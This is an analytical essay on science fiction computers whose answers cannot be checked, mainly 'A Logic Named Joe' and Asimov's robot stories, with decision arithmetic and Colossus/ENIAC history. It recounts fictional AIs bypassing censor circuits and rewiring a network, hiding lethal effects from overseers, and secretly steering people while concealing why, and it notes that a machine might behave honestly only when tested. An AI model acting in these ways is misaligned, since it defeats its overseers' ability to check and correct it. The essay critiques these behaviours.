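# Machines in science fiction whose answers humans cannot check

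## When a machine's answer cannot be checked

Since the 1940s, science fiction writers have told stories about computers whose answers nobody can test. Typically, a machine delivers a design, a prediction, an order or a text, and somebody has to decide what to do with it without any independent way of telling whether it is right or safe. Some characters use the answer, some lock it away or smash the machine, and many end up obeying it. They range from household comedy to Cold War thriller, but the decision has a structure that a reader can work out with simple arithmetic, without having read the stories.

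### Finding and checking

Around 1960, the future mathematician Carl Pomerance had five minutes in a school contest to factor 8,051, or write it as a product of smaller whole numbers, without a calculator. He recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) that he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick he was sure existed, then turned to plain division too late to solve the problem. The answer is 83 × 97. Finding it by trying the prime numbers in order takes 22 failed attempts before reaching 83, while checking it takes one multiplication.

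The gap between finding factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* once carried an estimate that a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. By 1994 a method Pomerance devised had factored it, and checking the result still took only one long multiplication. Pomerance points out that when a method ends with the claim that one number divides another, anyone can test the claim, so nobody needs a theorem that the method works in general. The test works even if the machine is badly built and its programmer is dishonest.

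Checking an output here means establishing that it is correct or safe by some means other than the machine's own word. An output is whatever a machine delivers, from a number to a battle order.

Claims that something is absent are harder to check than claims that something exists. To confirm by division that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, a person with a pencil must try all 24 primes below 90. "This drug is harmless" is also a claim of absence, but there is no finite list of things to try. If the drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of ending with no deaths from it. If the harm takes twenty years to appear, a two-year trial will miss it however many people take part.

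### Why an output may resist checking

The simplest reason people cannot check a machine's answer is that the calculation is too long. The War Department (1946) announced that ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, could carry out more than ten million additions in five minutes. Each addition is easy, but a clerk who repeated one every ten seconds, eight hours a day with no days off, would need about nine and a half years to check them all. A second machine can sometimes help. For example, a small, trusted program can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, which is then called a machine-checked proof.

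An output may also depend on concepts that people lack. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), a survey of the computer stories of its day, describes "Alicia Marches on Washington", a story from *The Saturday Evening Post* in which a woman tries to return $86.16 that the tax office refunded to her in error. The "boss" she finally reaches is a computer, in charge because "no human brain could grasp the complexities of the system", and it replies that it does not make mistakes. She knows it is wrong about her refund, but nobody can tell whether it is right about everything else.

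Some outputs can be tested only by using them or waiting to see what happens. In "The Predicting Machine", another story in Ascher's survey, the United Nations asks a computer to describe the world in the year 2200. It answers, "One world under God." Further questions reveal that this is because humanity will be extinct. The delegates cannot test any of this without waiting until 2200. The first answer also shows that an output can be true and still mislead, since the delegates could have taken it as good news. A new vaccine or an engine built on an unfamiliar principle presents a somewhat similar problem, though people can at least try it on a small scale first.

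The last reason is that inspecting an answer may itself cause harm. Running an unknown program to see what it does lets it act. Similarly, someone who opens a sealed envelope to check for poison is exposed to any poison inside before they can decide whether to take the risk.

### Checking without understanding

Someone can check that an answer is correct without understanding why it is correct. A pupil can check the answer to the contest problem by multiplying 83 by 97, without knowing where those numbers came from. The trick that Pomerance missed is to see that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares, a² − b², always factors into (a − b) × (a + b), which here gives (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A pupil who sees this can factor other numbers of the same form.

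People often work with machines they don't understand. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes a former engineer who repaired one of Britain's secret code-breaking computers from a few circuit diagrams. He recalled that what the machine was doing "was not for me to know". In Isaac Asimov's story "The Feeling of Power", which Ascher also discusses, a whole society lacks this understanding. Computers do all the arithmetic, nobody remembers how they work, and people react with disbelief when a man multiplies with pencil and paper.

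An incomprehensible answer from a machine is much less of a problem if somebody can check it, so a character who complains that the answer is incomprehensible has not yet given a reason to refuse it. Understanding becomes urgent when nobody can check the answer, because a person who sees why it ought to be right has some reason to accept it besides trust in the machine.

### What the characters can do

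People who receive an answer they cannot check can destroy it, lock it away, read it under limits, use it, obey it or study it. Destruction is the oldest response in fiction. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a country gets rid of its machinery after a philosopher argues that machines may evolve minds and enslave their makers. Destruction is also the only choice that nobody can reverse, and it removes the benefit along with the danger.

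Locking the output away and reading it under limits are both forms of containment, which uses isolation, secrecy, locks or a short list of permitted readers to limit what a machine or its output can reach. Containment keeps the benefit available for later, but also the danger, so the outcome depends on the people who control access. Study is slower and aims to find a way for someone to check the output.

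Using a machine's answers can look the same from outside as obeying them. A general who weighs a computer's plan before adopting it has used it, but one who adopts every plan because the computer produced it has stopped deciding. This can happen even with an oracle, a machine that only answers questions. Obedience also gives power to anyone who can manipulate the machine, whatever the machine's intentions. In "2066: Election Day" a computer selects the president of the United States by testing the candidates, and a small group of men who know exactly how it works pick the winner by fooling it. In "Sam Hall" the chief programmer of a police state starts a revolution by slipping records of an imaginary rebel into the government's computer. The citizens in the first story and the police in the second don't realize that someone has manipulated the machine they rely on.

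### How sure is sure enough

A simple rule connects the stakes with the confidence a person needs. Let g be the gain if the output is right, l the loss if it is wrong, and p the probability that it is right. On average, use brings p × g − (1 − p) × l. If leaving the output alone brings nothing either way, use pays only when that sum is above zero, which means only when

p > l / (g + l).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. For a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, it is a 99% chance of being right, and for a gain of 99 and a loss of 1, it is a 1% chance. It can therefore be reasonable to try an unlikely cure on a dying patient and unreasonable to make a change that would very probably improve a reactor's safety system.

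Writers of fiction rarely let their characters safely ignore the machine's output, because there is usually an enemy, a plague or at least a deadline. If refusing to use the answer does harm c, the threshold falls to (l − c) / (g + l). With the same gain of 1 and loss of 99, a harm of 50 from refusing lowers the required confidence from 99% to 49%. Anyone who wants a cautious committee to use a machine's answer, including the machine itself, can therefore leave the answer unchanged and try to make the committee more afraid of refusing it.

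The rule puts gains and losses on one scale, which is awkward when the gain is money and the loss is lives. It relies only on an average, even where one bad result would end everything. As l grows without bound, the threshold approaches certainty, which no real evidence can provide. The rule also does not specify where p comes from.

When a machine's answer cannot be checked, people usually judge it by the machine's track record, the list of its earlier outputs that turned out right or wrong. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a formula, the rule of succession, for turning such a list into a probability. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (s + 1) / (n + 2). The formula comes from treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, weighting each rate by how well it predicts the record, and taking the average.

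After 98 right answers in a row, the formula gives 99/100. This equals the break-even probability for a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, so a strict user would ask for one more success. In general, for a gain g and a loss l, an unbroken run must be longer than l/g − 1. When the possible loss is a million times the gain, that means a million correct answers, and no machine in fiction has had that many answers checked. With one wrong answer on the list, the machine in the 99% case needs 197 right ones to reach break-even and 198 to pass it, about twice as many as before.

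All of this holds only if the next question is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Ninety-eight correct weather forecasts are little evidence that a machine's first design for a weapon will be sound. The condition is especially hard to meet when nobody can check the next answer, because a track record contains only answers that somebody managed to check, so the next answer already differs from all of them. The record would be perfect even if the machine had a fault that appeared only in very large problems, or answered honestly only when it expected a test.

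Laplace saw that a record is only part of the evidence. He applied his rule to five thousand years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who understood the motions behind day and night would put the odds far higher. Understanding can also lower the odds, since an engineer who knows how a machine produces its answers may see why it will get the ninety-ninth question wrong.

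### The machines behind the stories

The first large electronic computers gave answers that their users could check. Colossus worked on a German teleprinter cipher that the code-breakers at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, called Tunny. The German machine scrambled each message with twelve wheels, and the code-breakers had to find the wheels' starting positions to read it. Copeland explains in *Colossus* that the mathematician William Tutte found a way to recognise the right position for the first two wheels: it would agree with the scrambled text around 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Counting the agreements by hand might have taken several hundred years for one long message, but Colossus counted them at 5,000 characters a second.

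Colossus produced only counts that pointed to probable settings of the German cipher machine. Code-breakers worked out the remaining settings, at first by hand, and typed the message into a replica of the machine. If everything was right, readable German came out. As with factoring a large number, finding the answer took enormous labour, but there was little doubt about it once it was found. An earlier machine, Heath Robinson, sometimes gave different results for the same problem, a fault that operators could detect by running the problem again.

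Ten of these machines were running by the end of the war. Churchill ordered them destroyed, but Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept two, the last until about 1960. The Official Secrets Act barred the staff from talking about the machines, and the public knew nothing of them. In January 1972 the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, refused the computer scientist Brian Randell's request to lift the secrecy. The BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* quotes Heath's reply that the operation "still has important current implications".

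*A Turing Enigma* (Randell, 2012) recounts how the government released photographs of Colossus on 25 October 1975. The following June, Randell described the machine at a conference in Los Alamos, in a paper from which officials had removed any explicit statement that it broke codes. John Mauchly, co-inventor of ENIAC, was in the audience and learned that his was not the first electronic computer. The full wartime report on the Tunny work stayed secret until June 2000. The British novelist D. F. Jones had named a fictional computer Colossus in a 1966 novel, nine years before the photographs came out.

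The US Army built ENIAC in secret, under the name Project PX, and then showed it to the press in February 1946. At the demonstration it calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, while the shell would have taken 30 to reach its target. The War Department said that ENIAC's first problem would have taken trained human calculators 100 man-years. ENIAC's staff finished it in two weeks, spending two hours of that on electronic computing and the rest on reviewing the results and the details of operation. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, identifies the machine's first job as a test of a proposed design for the hydrogen bomb. The calculation revealed several flaws in the design, and according to an internal memo, nobody could have reached a solution without the machine.

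Newspapers reported little of the reviewing. Martin collected 43 articles from the time and found that reporters described ENIAC as a brain or a robot, and as intelligent, conscious and infallible. The *Los Alamos Times* marvelled that it worked without any of the mistakes a human calculator might make. The War Department had stated that the machine "cannot do creative thinking", and Mauchly repeated this to reporters, with little effect. The belief in infallible machines was much older. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) quotes Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 argument that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a man inside, since a pure machine would always win.

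Franklin also traces the giant computers of post-war fiction to the size of the real ones. Writers imagined a single huge installation that did the thinking for a whole society. This made its answers harder to check, because the society had no second machine to compare it with.

Most of the early stories came out in cheap American magazines. The *Computers* entry in the online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* lists artificial brains that turn on their makers in *Weird Tales* in 1926 and *Amazing Stories Quarterly* in 1930. *Astounding*, which John W. Campbell edited from the late 1930s, became the main magazine for a more argumentative kind of computer story, and *Galaxy* joined it in 1950. The March 1946 *Astounding* carried "A Logic Named Joe", by Will F. Jenkins, better known as Murray Leinster. Magazines go to the printer weeks before their cover date, so Leinster had almost certainly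 finished the story before the first headline about an electronic brain.

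## “A Logic Named Joe”: the machine kept in the cellar

*A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946), published the year the US Army first showed ENIAC to reporters, imagines a computer in every living room. These "logics" look like television sets with keys instead of dials. The owner punches keys for a programme, a video call, the weather forecast, a share price or help with a child's homework, and the result appears on the screen. The information comes from the "tank", a big building that holds recorded broadcasts and every known fact on "data plates" and connects to other tanks across the country. Relays in the tank (switches used in telephone equipment and early computers, according to the Computer History Museum) close to link each logic with the plates it needs.

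Censor circuits restrict access to some of the plates. In theory, a forbidden question brings up the message "Public Policy Forbids This Service". The narrator, who repairs logics for the company that makes them, explains that without these circuits children would ask about things they are too young to know.

One August a logic comes off the assembly line with a fault too small for precision gauges to measure. It passes the regular tests, and the company installs it in the Korlanovitch family's flat late on a Saturday night. The family goes out at noon the next day and leaves it on. By two o'clock Joe, as the narrator later calls it, has reached into the tank, bypassed the censor circuits and changed how every other logic responds. Screens announce a new service for anyone who wants to ask how to do something. According to the narrator, Joe means no harm, wants to work properly, and has found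 something logics could do that people hadn't thought of.

Until then a logic had looked things up and done sums. Now it combines facts from many plates into new methods. A store of known facts can produce something new because nobody has worked out everything that follows from them. The mathematician Alan Turing made a similar point four years later, in reply to critics who said a machine could never surprise anyone. He argued that people wrongly assume a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences (Turing, 1950). Chemists put the facts of chemistry on the plates, but no chemist has ever compared all of them with each other. The designers of the censor circuits had overlooked this. Their circuits could block a plate that held a dangerous fact, but they couldn't block a dangerous conclusion drawn from a dozen harmless plates, because it wasn't stored on any of them.

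### "Bound to be right"

The narrator's colleagues in the maintenance department try the new service as a joke. One asks how to get rid of his wife. The screen asks whether she is blonde or brunette, then describes a poison in an ordinary household product that kills only blonde women. It adds that this fact "has not been brought out by human experiment", that no court can convict him and that people probably won't even suspect him. The narrator thinks the answer is "bound to be right" because he believes logics, like other computing machines, can't make mistakes.

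The remark about human experiment should have made him less sure. Nobody has tested the poison on a person, and it would be wrong to do so, so only the machine's own reasoning supports its claim.

Turing also argues that the belief that machines cannot make mistakes confuses two meanings of "mistake". In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from its design. In an error of conclusion, the machine types out a false statement. The idealised machines that philosophers like to discuss have no faults by definition, so in the first sense they never make mistakes. But a machine in perfect order could still type "0 = 1" repeatedly, and one that draws general conclusions from observations will sometimes draw wrong ones.

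The narrator's inference fails on both counts. A mechanical fault produced Joe, so the poison recipe comes from a machine that isn't working as its designers intended. The men in the maintenance department don't know about Joe yet, but they have just seen a censor block fail to appear, which is decent evidence that something has broken. Even a logic that worked properly could give wrong answers if some of the facts on the plates were false. MacTutor, the University of St Andrews's history of mathematics site, quotes Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, as saying that people had twice asked him whether his machine would give the right answers if given the wrong figures, and that he could not understand the confusion behind the question.

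A long chain of reasoning makes the problem worse. Suppose an answer depends on 100 stored facts, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and flawless arithmetic does not raise it. The murder recipe also includes a prediction about a jury, which no one is likely to have put on a data plate.

The narrator still sensibly calls the tank and raises the alarm. By the break-even rule, he needs very little confidence that the recipe works to justify calling, because a needless call does almost no harm and a working recipe could get people killed.

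Nothing in the story proves him wrong about the machine. Every answer that somebody tries seems to work, including one that shouldn't. A man who asks for perpetual motion gets a design for tiny wheels that turn because molecules jostle them. In reality the molecules would push such a wheel backwards as often as forwards, and at an even temperature nobody could get useful work out of it. Leinster can decide that his machine is infallible, but his characters have only a couple of days of successes to go on. Joe had also passed the factory's tests. Turing describes a short program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they hadn't tried.

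### Correct answers and safe answers

Even if every answer is correct, the town is in serious trouble by Monday, though the trouble starts mildly. A drunk man asks how to hide his drinking from his wife, and the screen recommends a dose of a particular shampoo, which it describes as harmless. Five minutes after taking it he is sober, which confirms that the remedy works but not that it is harmless. He patents it and gets rich. Somebody else learns an attractive way to serve leftover soup. Researchers at an electrical company have spent thirty years trying to make a vacuum tube that needs no heated filament, and one of them learns how from his logic.

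A fourteen-year-old asks how to make a lot of money fast and gets the design for an excellent counterfeiting device. The authorities catch him three days later, and they can tell his money from real money only because he tinkered with a printer that already worked. A bank president jokingly asks how to rob his own bank, reads the answer and shouts for the police. There are 54 more robberies than usual in the next twenty-four hours, and investigators never work out how the thieves carried out some of them. Another child asks how to find buried treasure and builds a machine that gets him a bank's gold reserve. Nobody can explain how the machine works.

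The same service gives instructions for the soup and the robberies, and both sets work. The counterfeits are harmful because they are convincing, and a murder recipe would have been safer with a mistake in it. Confirming that an answer is correct therefore doesn't show that it is safe to release, and for some questions it shows that the answer is dangerous.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this kind of danger an "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom points out that a person who wants to do harm has to search through countless methods for a good one, so drawing attention to a promising method helps that person even if it is already in print. The logics do the whole search for their users, and after the first question about the unwanted wife, the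 screen stays blank for just half a second.

Whether a correct answer is safe also depends on how many people get it. One boy with perfect counterfeit money is a nuisance, but on Monday a technician at the tank reports that demand for counterfeiting instructions is growing by the minute. People have also found out how to shift money from bank to bank, and the technician fears that everybody will soon be bankrupt except those who thought to ask.

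Acting on some of the answers would affect everyone. A retired preacher asks how to cure the human race of lust, and learns that a transmitter sending out a certain pattern of waves would do it. The only way to test the transmitter is to switch it on, and by then it would have changed everyone. Luckily, he tries to raise the money from the public and never thinks to ask the logic how to finance it. Another man asks how to bring in his own social system at once, without asking whether it would work.

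An innocent question can do harm too, because of what Joe does to answer it. Laurine, an old girlfriend of the narrator, has had four husbands and shot one of them. She asks how to find "Ducky", her pet name for the narrator. Joe can't find him at first because his home logic isn't listed under his name, so it starts a "secretarial service" that asks logic users for their names. As a demonstration, the service tells them their age, debts, arrests and marital troubles, and it will do the same for anyone who types in a neighbour's name. When the narrator gives his name, the service asks whether anyone ever called him Ducky and connects him to Laurine's hotel room. Joe is more than an oracle, because it advertises for questions, rewires the network and invades a whole town's privacy to find one man.

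The Computer History Museum connects the story with arguments about what information a person should have access to. The censor circuits were one answer, and they sorted questions by subject. The technicians at the tank take the same approach, shutting off the plates about high explosives and trying to do the same for anything that might help a murderer. Blocking by subject would not have stopped the first recipe, which depended on the ingredients of a household product. To block every fact that might contribute to a murder, the technicians would have to block most of chemistry and much of cooking.

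### Finding the machine

The narrator begs the technician to shut down the tank. The technician replies that the tank has done the computing for every business office for years. It also distributes 94% of broadcasts, carries every call and keeps the record of every business agreement. Without it, he says, people would go back to "a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run". The narrator sees his point and compares shutting down the tank to giving up fire in the Stone Age or electricity in the twentieth century.

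The technician is probably right about the tank, but only on his assumption that the choice is between all the logics and none. He doesn't know that a single machine is responsible. Mr Korlanovitch had already stopped the disruption once without noticing, when he came home tired on Sunday evening and turned off the set. The advertisements disappeared everywhere until his children switched the set on again the next morning.

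The narrator works this out while driving around in a company car to avoid Laurine. The relays in the tank close only when a logic calls for them, so the tank can't have started the new service by itself. He also thinks that no human could have worked out the pattern of relays, which leaves a logic. He goes into a restaurant with a coin-operated logic and asks it three questions:

1. Can a logic be modified to help with long-term planning that is beyond human brains? It can.
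2. How big is the modification? It is microscopic, too small for gauges to check, and comes about only through a very unlikely accident that has happened once.
3. How can someone get hold of the result of that accident, to do this "highly necessary work"? The screen gives the Korlanovitch address.

He believes these answers because he thinks logics can't lie. This reasoning is no better than it was on Sunday, but a wrong address would only waste a drive across town. He swaps Joe for a spare logic from the back of the car and calls his office on the new one. The call goes through without an advertisement, so he knows he has the right machine.

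Joe gives its address to a man who has come to disconnect it, which is a little surprising because the narrator suspects that Joe may have hidden its peculiarity in the factory to avoid being scrapped. Joe apparently doesn't consider why people ask their questions. If it did, it would have been much harder to catch, but it might also have refused to explain how to murder someone.

### The switch and the axe

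The narrator tells the company that he fell down some steps and smashed the logic. He pays for it and puts Joe in his cellar. The company would salvage parts even from a broken machine, and the faulty part might end up in another logic because nobody can measure the fault. That is a good reason not to hand Joe in, but it is a reason to destroy every piece of the machine rather than keep it in working order.

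He keeps Joe because he might want to use it. Joe could easily make him a couple of million dollars. If he gets fed up with being old, he could connect Joe just long enough to ask how an old man can stop being old. He adds that the secret couldn't be available to everyone, because children need room to grow up.

A better reason to switch Joe on, which the narrator doesn't mention, is that the service might solve medical problems. It had already given a researcher the answer to a problem his company had worked on for thirty years. The narrator also never considers letting an expert study the fault, though the accident that produced Joe could happen again on any assembly line, and destroying Joe with an axe wouldn't prevent that.

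The events of Sunday and Monday give the narrator reason to destroy Joe with an axe. Besides the preacher and the robbers, a group calling themselves Superior Men were asking about weapons they could use to take over. Destroying Joe would also end the narrator's own temptation to turn it back on, since he couldn't change his mind afterwards.

His plan to ask one quick question is riskier than he makes it sound. Joe needs the tank to answer anything, and access to the tank was all it needed to take over the other logics. That took two hours at most the first time. He might have time for a single question, but he doesn't know how fast Joe could do it again. The answer would also be very hard to check, since any harm might take years to appear. The wording is risky too, because he means to ask "How can a old guy not stay old?", and an old man who dies doesn't stay old either. He came close to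 seeing this problem himself when he thought of asking the service how to get out of his trouble with Laurine and realised that it would just tell him how to kill her.

Eric Swedin and David Ferro, who wrote a study of the story, read it as a fable of temptation. The last page supports them, as does much of what comes before. The boy and the bank president ask their questions only because they see an invitation on a screen. The narrator's wife is furious that the logics are giving away everyone's secrets and tells him to stop it at once, then hangs up to look up the secrets of the woman across the street. My one qualification is that temptation doesn't explain why the tank is so hard to shut down. The town depends on it, and would even if everyone there could resist temptation. The story came first in *Astounding*'s reader poll, and NBC later adapted it for radio as *A Logic Named Joe* (1950),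 an episode of *Dimension X*.

Temptation also makes one man's cellar a poor place to keep such a machine. The narrator expects to use either the switch or the axe sooner or later. Leaving the axe aside, if he has a 5% chance of giving in each year, the chance that he does so within twenty years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If he is equally likely to use the axe in any given year, the switch and the axe are equally likely to come first. His actual chance of giving in each year probably rises with age, because an offer of youth means more to a man of seventy than to a man of forty.

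A second keeper would reduce the risk. If the cellar had two locks, and each keyholder independently had a 5% chance of giving in each year, the chance of both giving in during the same year would be 0.25%. Over twenty years, the risk would fall to about 5%. In practice, the keyholders might talk each other into it, and a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Bostrom warns that "secrets have a special allure", since anyone who discovers that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

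Nobody can stop the narrator from switching Joe on, and nobody would know if he did. He also has children in the house, whom he describes as hell-cats, and children started Joe's second day of trouble. He has already given away the secret by telling the whole story, including where the machine is, to somebody he calls "fella".

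## Asimov's machines: trust in the design instead of the answer

The repairman in Leinster's story trusts a logic's answers because he thinks machines can't make mistakes. Isaac Asimov gave his characters a better reason. In his introduction to *The Complete Robot* (1982), he recalls coming to see robots as industrial products that practical engineers would build with safety features. If those features work, people can act on a robot's answer without checking it, because the robot would never give an answer that hurt anyone.

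Under the Three Laws of Robotics, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with this First Law, and protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) links nine stories through the memories of Susan Calvin, a "robopsychologist" who works out from the Laws how robots will behave. The Laws act like pressures whose strengths engineers can adjust. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury tell a robot to fetch selenium from a pool where gases would corrode it. The order is weak because they gave it casually, and the robot's makers have strengthened its urge to protect itself because it was expensive. At a certain distance from the pool the two pressures balance, so the robot keeps circling it.

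"Little Lost Robot" shows that a robot can keep working with an altered First Law, so nobody can check that a robot is safe by seeing whether it still runs. In another story, a father assures his wife of the opposite, that a robot would stop working long before enough could go wrong to alter the law. In "Little Lost Robot," robots at a space research base keep dragging technicians out of harmless doses of radiation, so the government has Calvin's company, U.S. Robots, build a few that will not harm people but need not rescue them. The company doesn't tell Calvin, its head psychologist.

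Anyone who trusts a machine's design also has to trust everyone who could have changed it. The altered robots have worked for nine months without obvious trouble when an irritated physicist tells one of them to go lose itself. It hides among 62 ordinary robots of the same model. Calvin interviews all 63 for five hours and cannot tell which one is lying. She wants to destroy them all, but a colleague objects that they cost $30,000 each, and she eventually catches the robot with a trick.

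### The ship with no controls

"Escape!", which appeared in *Astounding* in August 1945, begins as Calvin returns from that episode. A rival company, Consolidated, has brought U.S. Robots about five tons of data on interstellar travel and wants an engine. Consolidated's own computer has broken down, and U.S. Robots suspects this problem broke it. Consolidated offers $100,000 for showing what makes the problem insoluble, or $200,000 plus building costs and a quarter of the profits for a solution.

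Calvin's colleague Alfred Lanning explains how a question could wreck a computer. The First Law stops it from handing over a design that would kill people. If its owners urgently demand an answer anyway, it can neither answer nor refuse, and the conflict may burn out its brain. The breakdown at Consolidated therefore suggested that something in the problem was lethal.

U.S. Robots' computer, the Brain, has the personality of a child, which Calvin expects to make it more resilient. She plans to feed it the data one sheet at a time. She tells it to return any sheet that involves harm to people, and adds that in this case "we don't mind", even about death. Once the company knows which sheet is dangerous, it can collect the smaller fee and work on its own engine.

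The plan is a sensible way to locate the danger, but the Brain never hands back a sheet. It takes in the equivalent of seventeen fat volumes of mathematical physics and announces that it can build a ship in about two months. Calvin, alarmed, suggests that the Brain has had a mild breakdown and only imagines it has a solution. Lanning wonders whether the problem was ever dangerous, since Consolidated's computer might have failed for some ordinary mechanical reason. The Brain's cheerful reply is consistent with both ideas, and also with a real solution.

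They let it build the ship. When the construction robots stop moving, Greg Powell, one of the company's field testers, asks Lanning whether the ship is complete. Lanning replies, "Now how can I tell?" His evidence is that no spare pieces are lying about and the inside is shiny.

Powell and his partner, Mike Donovan, go into the ship to look around. Powell has already explained that the company gives them such jobs because it would be no loss if they didn't come back. They find bare metal rooms, two chairs, a window and one dial marked in parsecs, a unit of about 3.26 light years. They see no engine or controls, so Powell concludes that the ship can't fly. Then they find the door won't open, and when they get back to the window, they see that they are in space.

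Powell's reasoning was a mistake here because the Brain had been working on a problem no engineer had solved, and its engine was quite likely to look like nothing Powell had seen. The same reasoning would have been fine for a ship that people had designed.

The men can hear radio messages but cannot reply, and the ship provides only baked beans and milk. On Earth, Calvin dares not ask the Brain outright whether the men will die, because the question might destroy it and the Brain is flying the ship. Meanwhile the mathematician Peter Bogert rechecks the engine figures the Brain supplied, and two hours later he has worked out that neither matter nor life can exist during the jump between stars.

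Bogert could have done those two hours of work before anyone boarded the ship. The engineers couldn't follow the whole design, but one of them could follow the part that mattered most to the passengers. The claim that nobody can check a machine's work is often too broad, and people who believe it may not look for the parts that somebody can check.

Calvin works out what the Brain has been hiding. The jump kills the passengers, but they come back to life at the other end. Consolidated's computer burned out when it reached the equation that meant death. The Brain could continue past the equation and find that the death was temporary because Calvin had told it that nobody minded about death, which weakened the First Law's pressure just enough. The discovery still unbalanced the Brain slightly, and it coped by playing practical jokes. While they are dead, Powell hears an advertisement for coffins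 and Donovan hears a sermon about hellfire.

The Brain keeps quiet about the jump because the subject is painful and the truth would spoil its joke. When Calvin asks whether the jump will hurt the men, it falls silent, then complains that she spoils everything. By then the ship has carried them 300,000 parsecs, or nearly a million light years, and it brings them home unharmed.

The First Law kept the two men alive, as it was supposed to, which arguably vindicates the design. But it guaranteed less than the engineers assumed. The Brain could still decide for itself that a temporary death doesn't count as harm, frighten the men badly, and conceal all of it from the people responsible for them. Calvin had also loosened the safeguard to get an answer, without knowing by how much. She says afterwards that the First Law can never be broken, but when Lanning told her before the men returned that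 the Brain couldn't break it, she said she couldn't be sure of anything.

A mouse would have made a better first passenger. If it had come back alive, the engineers would have known that an animal could survive the trip, though not that it had died temporarily on the way. Under the break-even rule, the passengers also need more confidence in the ship than the company does. The company stands to gain the most valuable invention in the world and to lose two employees it regards as expendable. Powell and Donovan, whom the company doesn't consult, have much less to gain and could lose their lives.

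### Four Machines and their small errors

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set about two decades later. Four computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, now run the world's economy. War, famine and unemployment have ended. People follow the Machines' advice because it is good, and because they believe that the First Law makes the Machines act for human welfare.

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small things going wrong and fears they could be the first step towards another war. He asks Vincent Silver, the research director at U.S. Robots, to check the Machines for faults. Silver says that they correct themselves and cannot contain an error, and that no human could check them. A team of mathematicians spent years designing a brain that could do the same kind of design work. That brain did the calculations for a more complicated one, which did them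 for the next, and the tenth such step produced the Machines. Neither Silver nor anyone else has inspected the circuits he vouches for.

In strict secrecy, Byerley next gives a Machine the data behind one of its steel decisions, along with the answer it gave and the surplus of steel that followed, and asks it to explain the discrepancy. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver can think of two reasons for this. The Machine may lack enough data, which he thinks unlikely, or the First Law may prevent it from dealing with evidence that it could have hurt someone.

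Byerley then visits the officials in charge of the four regions, who are not very worried. Ching, in the East, says waste is less than 0.1% of turnover. Byerley points out that it was nearer 0.001% in the Machine's first years, so it may have grown almost a hundredfold. Ching replies that the region's yeast industry, which feeds most of its people, has grown twentyfold and become far more complicated. Ngoma, in the Tropics, treats the Machine as a labour-saving device and doesn't expect too much of it. Szegeczowska, in Europe, suspects a mining company from the North has ignored the Machine's instructions.

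Mackenzie, in the North, is the only one of the four who knows robotics, and he explains why nobody could have misled the Machines with false data. If someone entered an average July temperature of 57°F for Iowa, the Machine would reject the figure because it conflicts with the rest of its data. To be accepted, a false figure would have to belong to a consistent set of false figures, and he thinks creating such a set is almost beyond human ability.

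The local explanations differ from Calvin's, which she gives at the end:

| What went wrong | The local explanation | Calvin's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An iodine plant in the East failed | A more efficient plant opened in the same city | Its manager, Vrasayana, moved to a job where he could do no harm |
| The Mexican Canal fell two months behind | The engineer, Villafranca, made a mistake | Villafranca lost control of an important project |
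| The Almaden mercury mines produced too little | The owners may not have consulted the Machine | The owners had to sell |
| World Steel made 20,000 tons too much | None | Its directors are losing their grip on the industry |
| A food plant in Tientsin laid off workers | Tastes in yeast changed | None |

Byerley has found that Vrasayana, Villafranca, five directors of World Steel and at least one man at the mining company belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who resent taking orders from Machines. He thinks they have been disobeying their instructions in order to discredit the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible jobs and make every applicant for such a job swear that they don't belong to it. He admits this would mean giving up some civil liberties.

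Calvin tells him that it won't work, because whenever an executive disobeys, the disobedience becomes part of the data for the next decision. The Machine learns how far he strays and in which direction, and adjusts its instructions so that his disobedience leads to the right result. Since the Society's members could not have caused the errors by disobeying, she concludes that the Machines made the errors on purpose. The Machines work for all of humanity, and in her view their First Law now forbids harm to humanity rather than to a single person. Economic chaos would harm humanity, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines. They are therefore quietly easing their enemies out of power, hurting each one as little as possible.

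She also reads the Machine's reply as a refusal to admit an explanation, not a claim that none exists. People would be unhappy if they learned that the Machines were steering them, and the First Law forbids the Machines to make people unhappy.

### Is the Machine broken or scheming?

Calvin's theory explains all the errors linked to the Society, which random faults would not. If one executive in twenty belonged to it, the chance that Vrasayana and Villafranca would both be members is only 1 in 400. But Byerley started with the troubles and then looked for members. He should also have started with a list of members and counted how many were doing well. The layoffs in Tientsin, which nobody connects with the Society, are a small sign that non-members have troubles too.

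Not all faults are random, and Calvin herself describes a mechanism that could go wrong in this way. Suppose the world needs 100,000 tons of steel from World Steel, and the Machine predicts that the company's disobedient directors will make a sixth less than it tells them to. It therefore tells them to make 120,000 tons. If they obey, they will make 20,000 tons too many, the same surplus that worries Byerley. A Machine that overestimated disobedience would make its worst errors with people who had a history of disobeying, many of them members of the Society, so its overcorrection would look like punishment.

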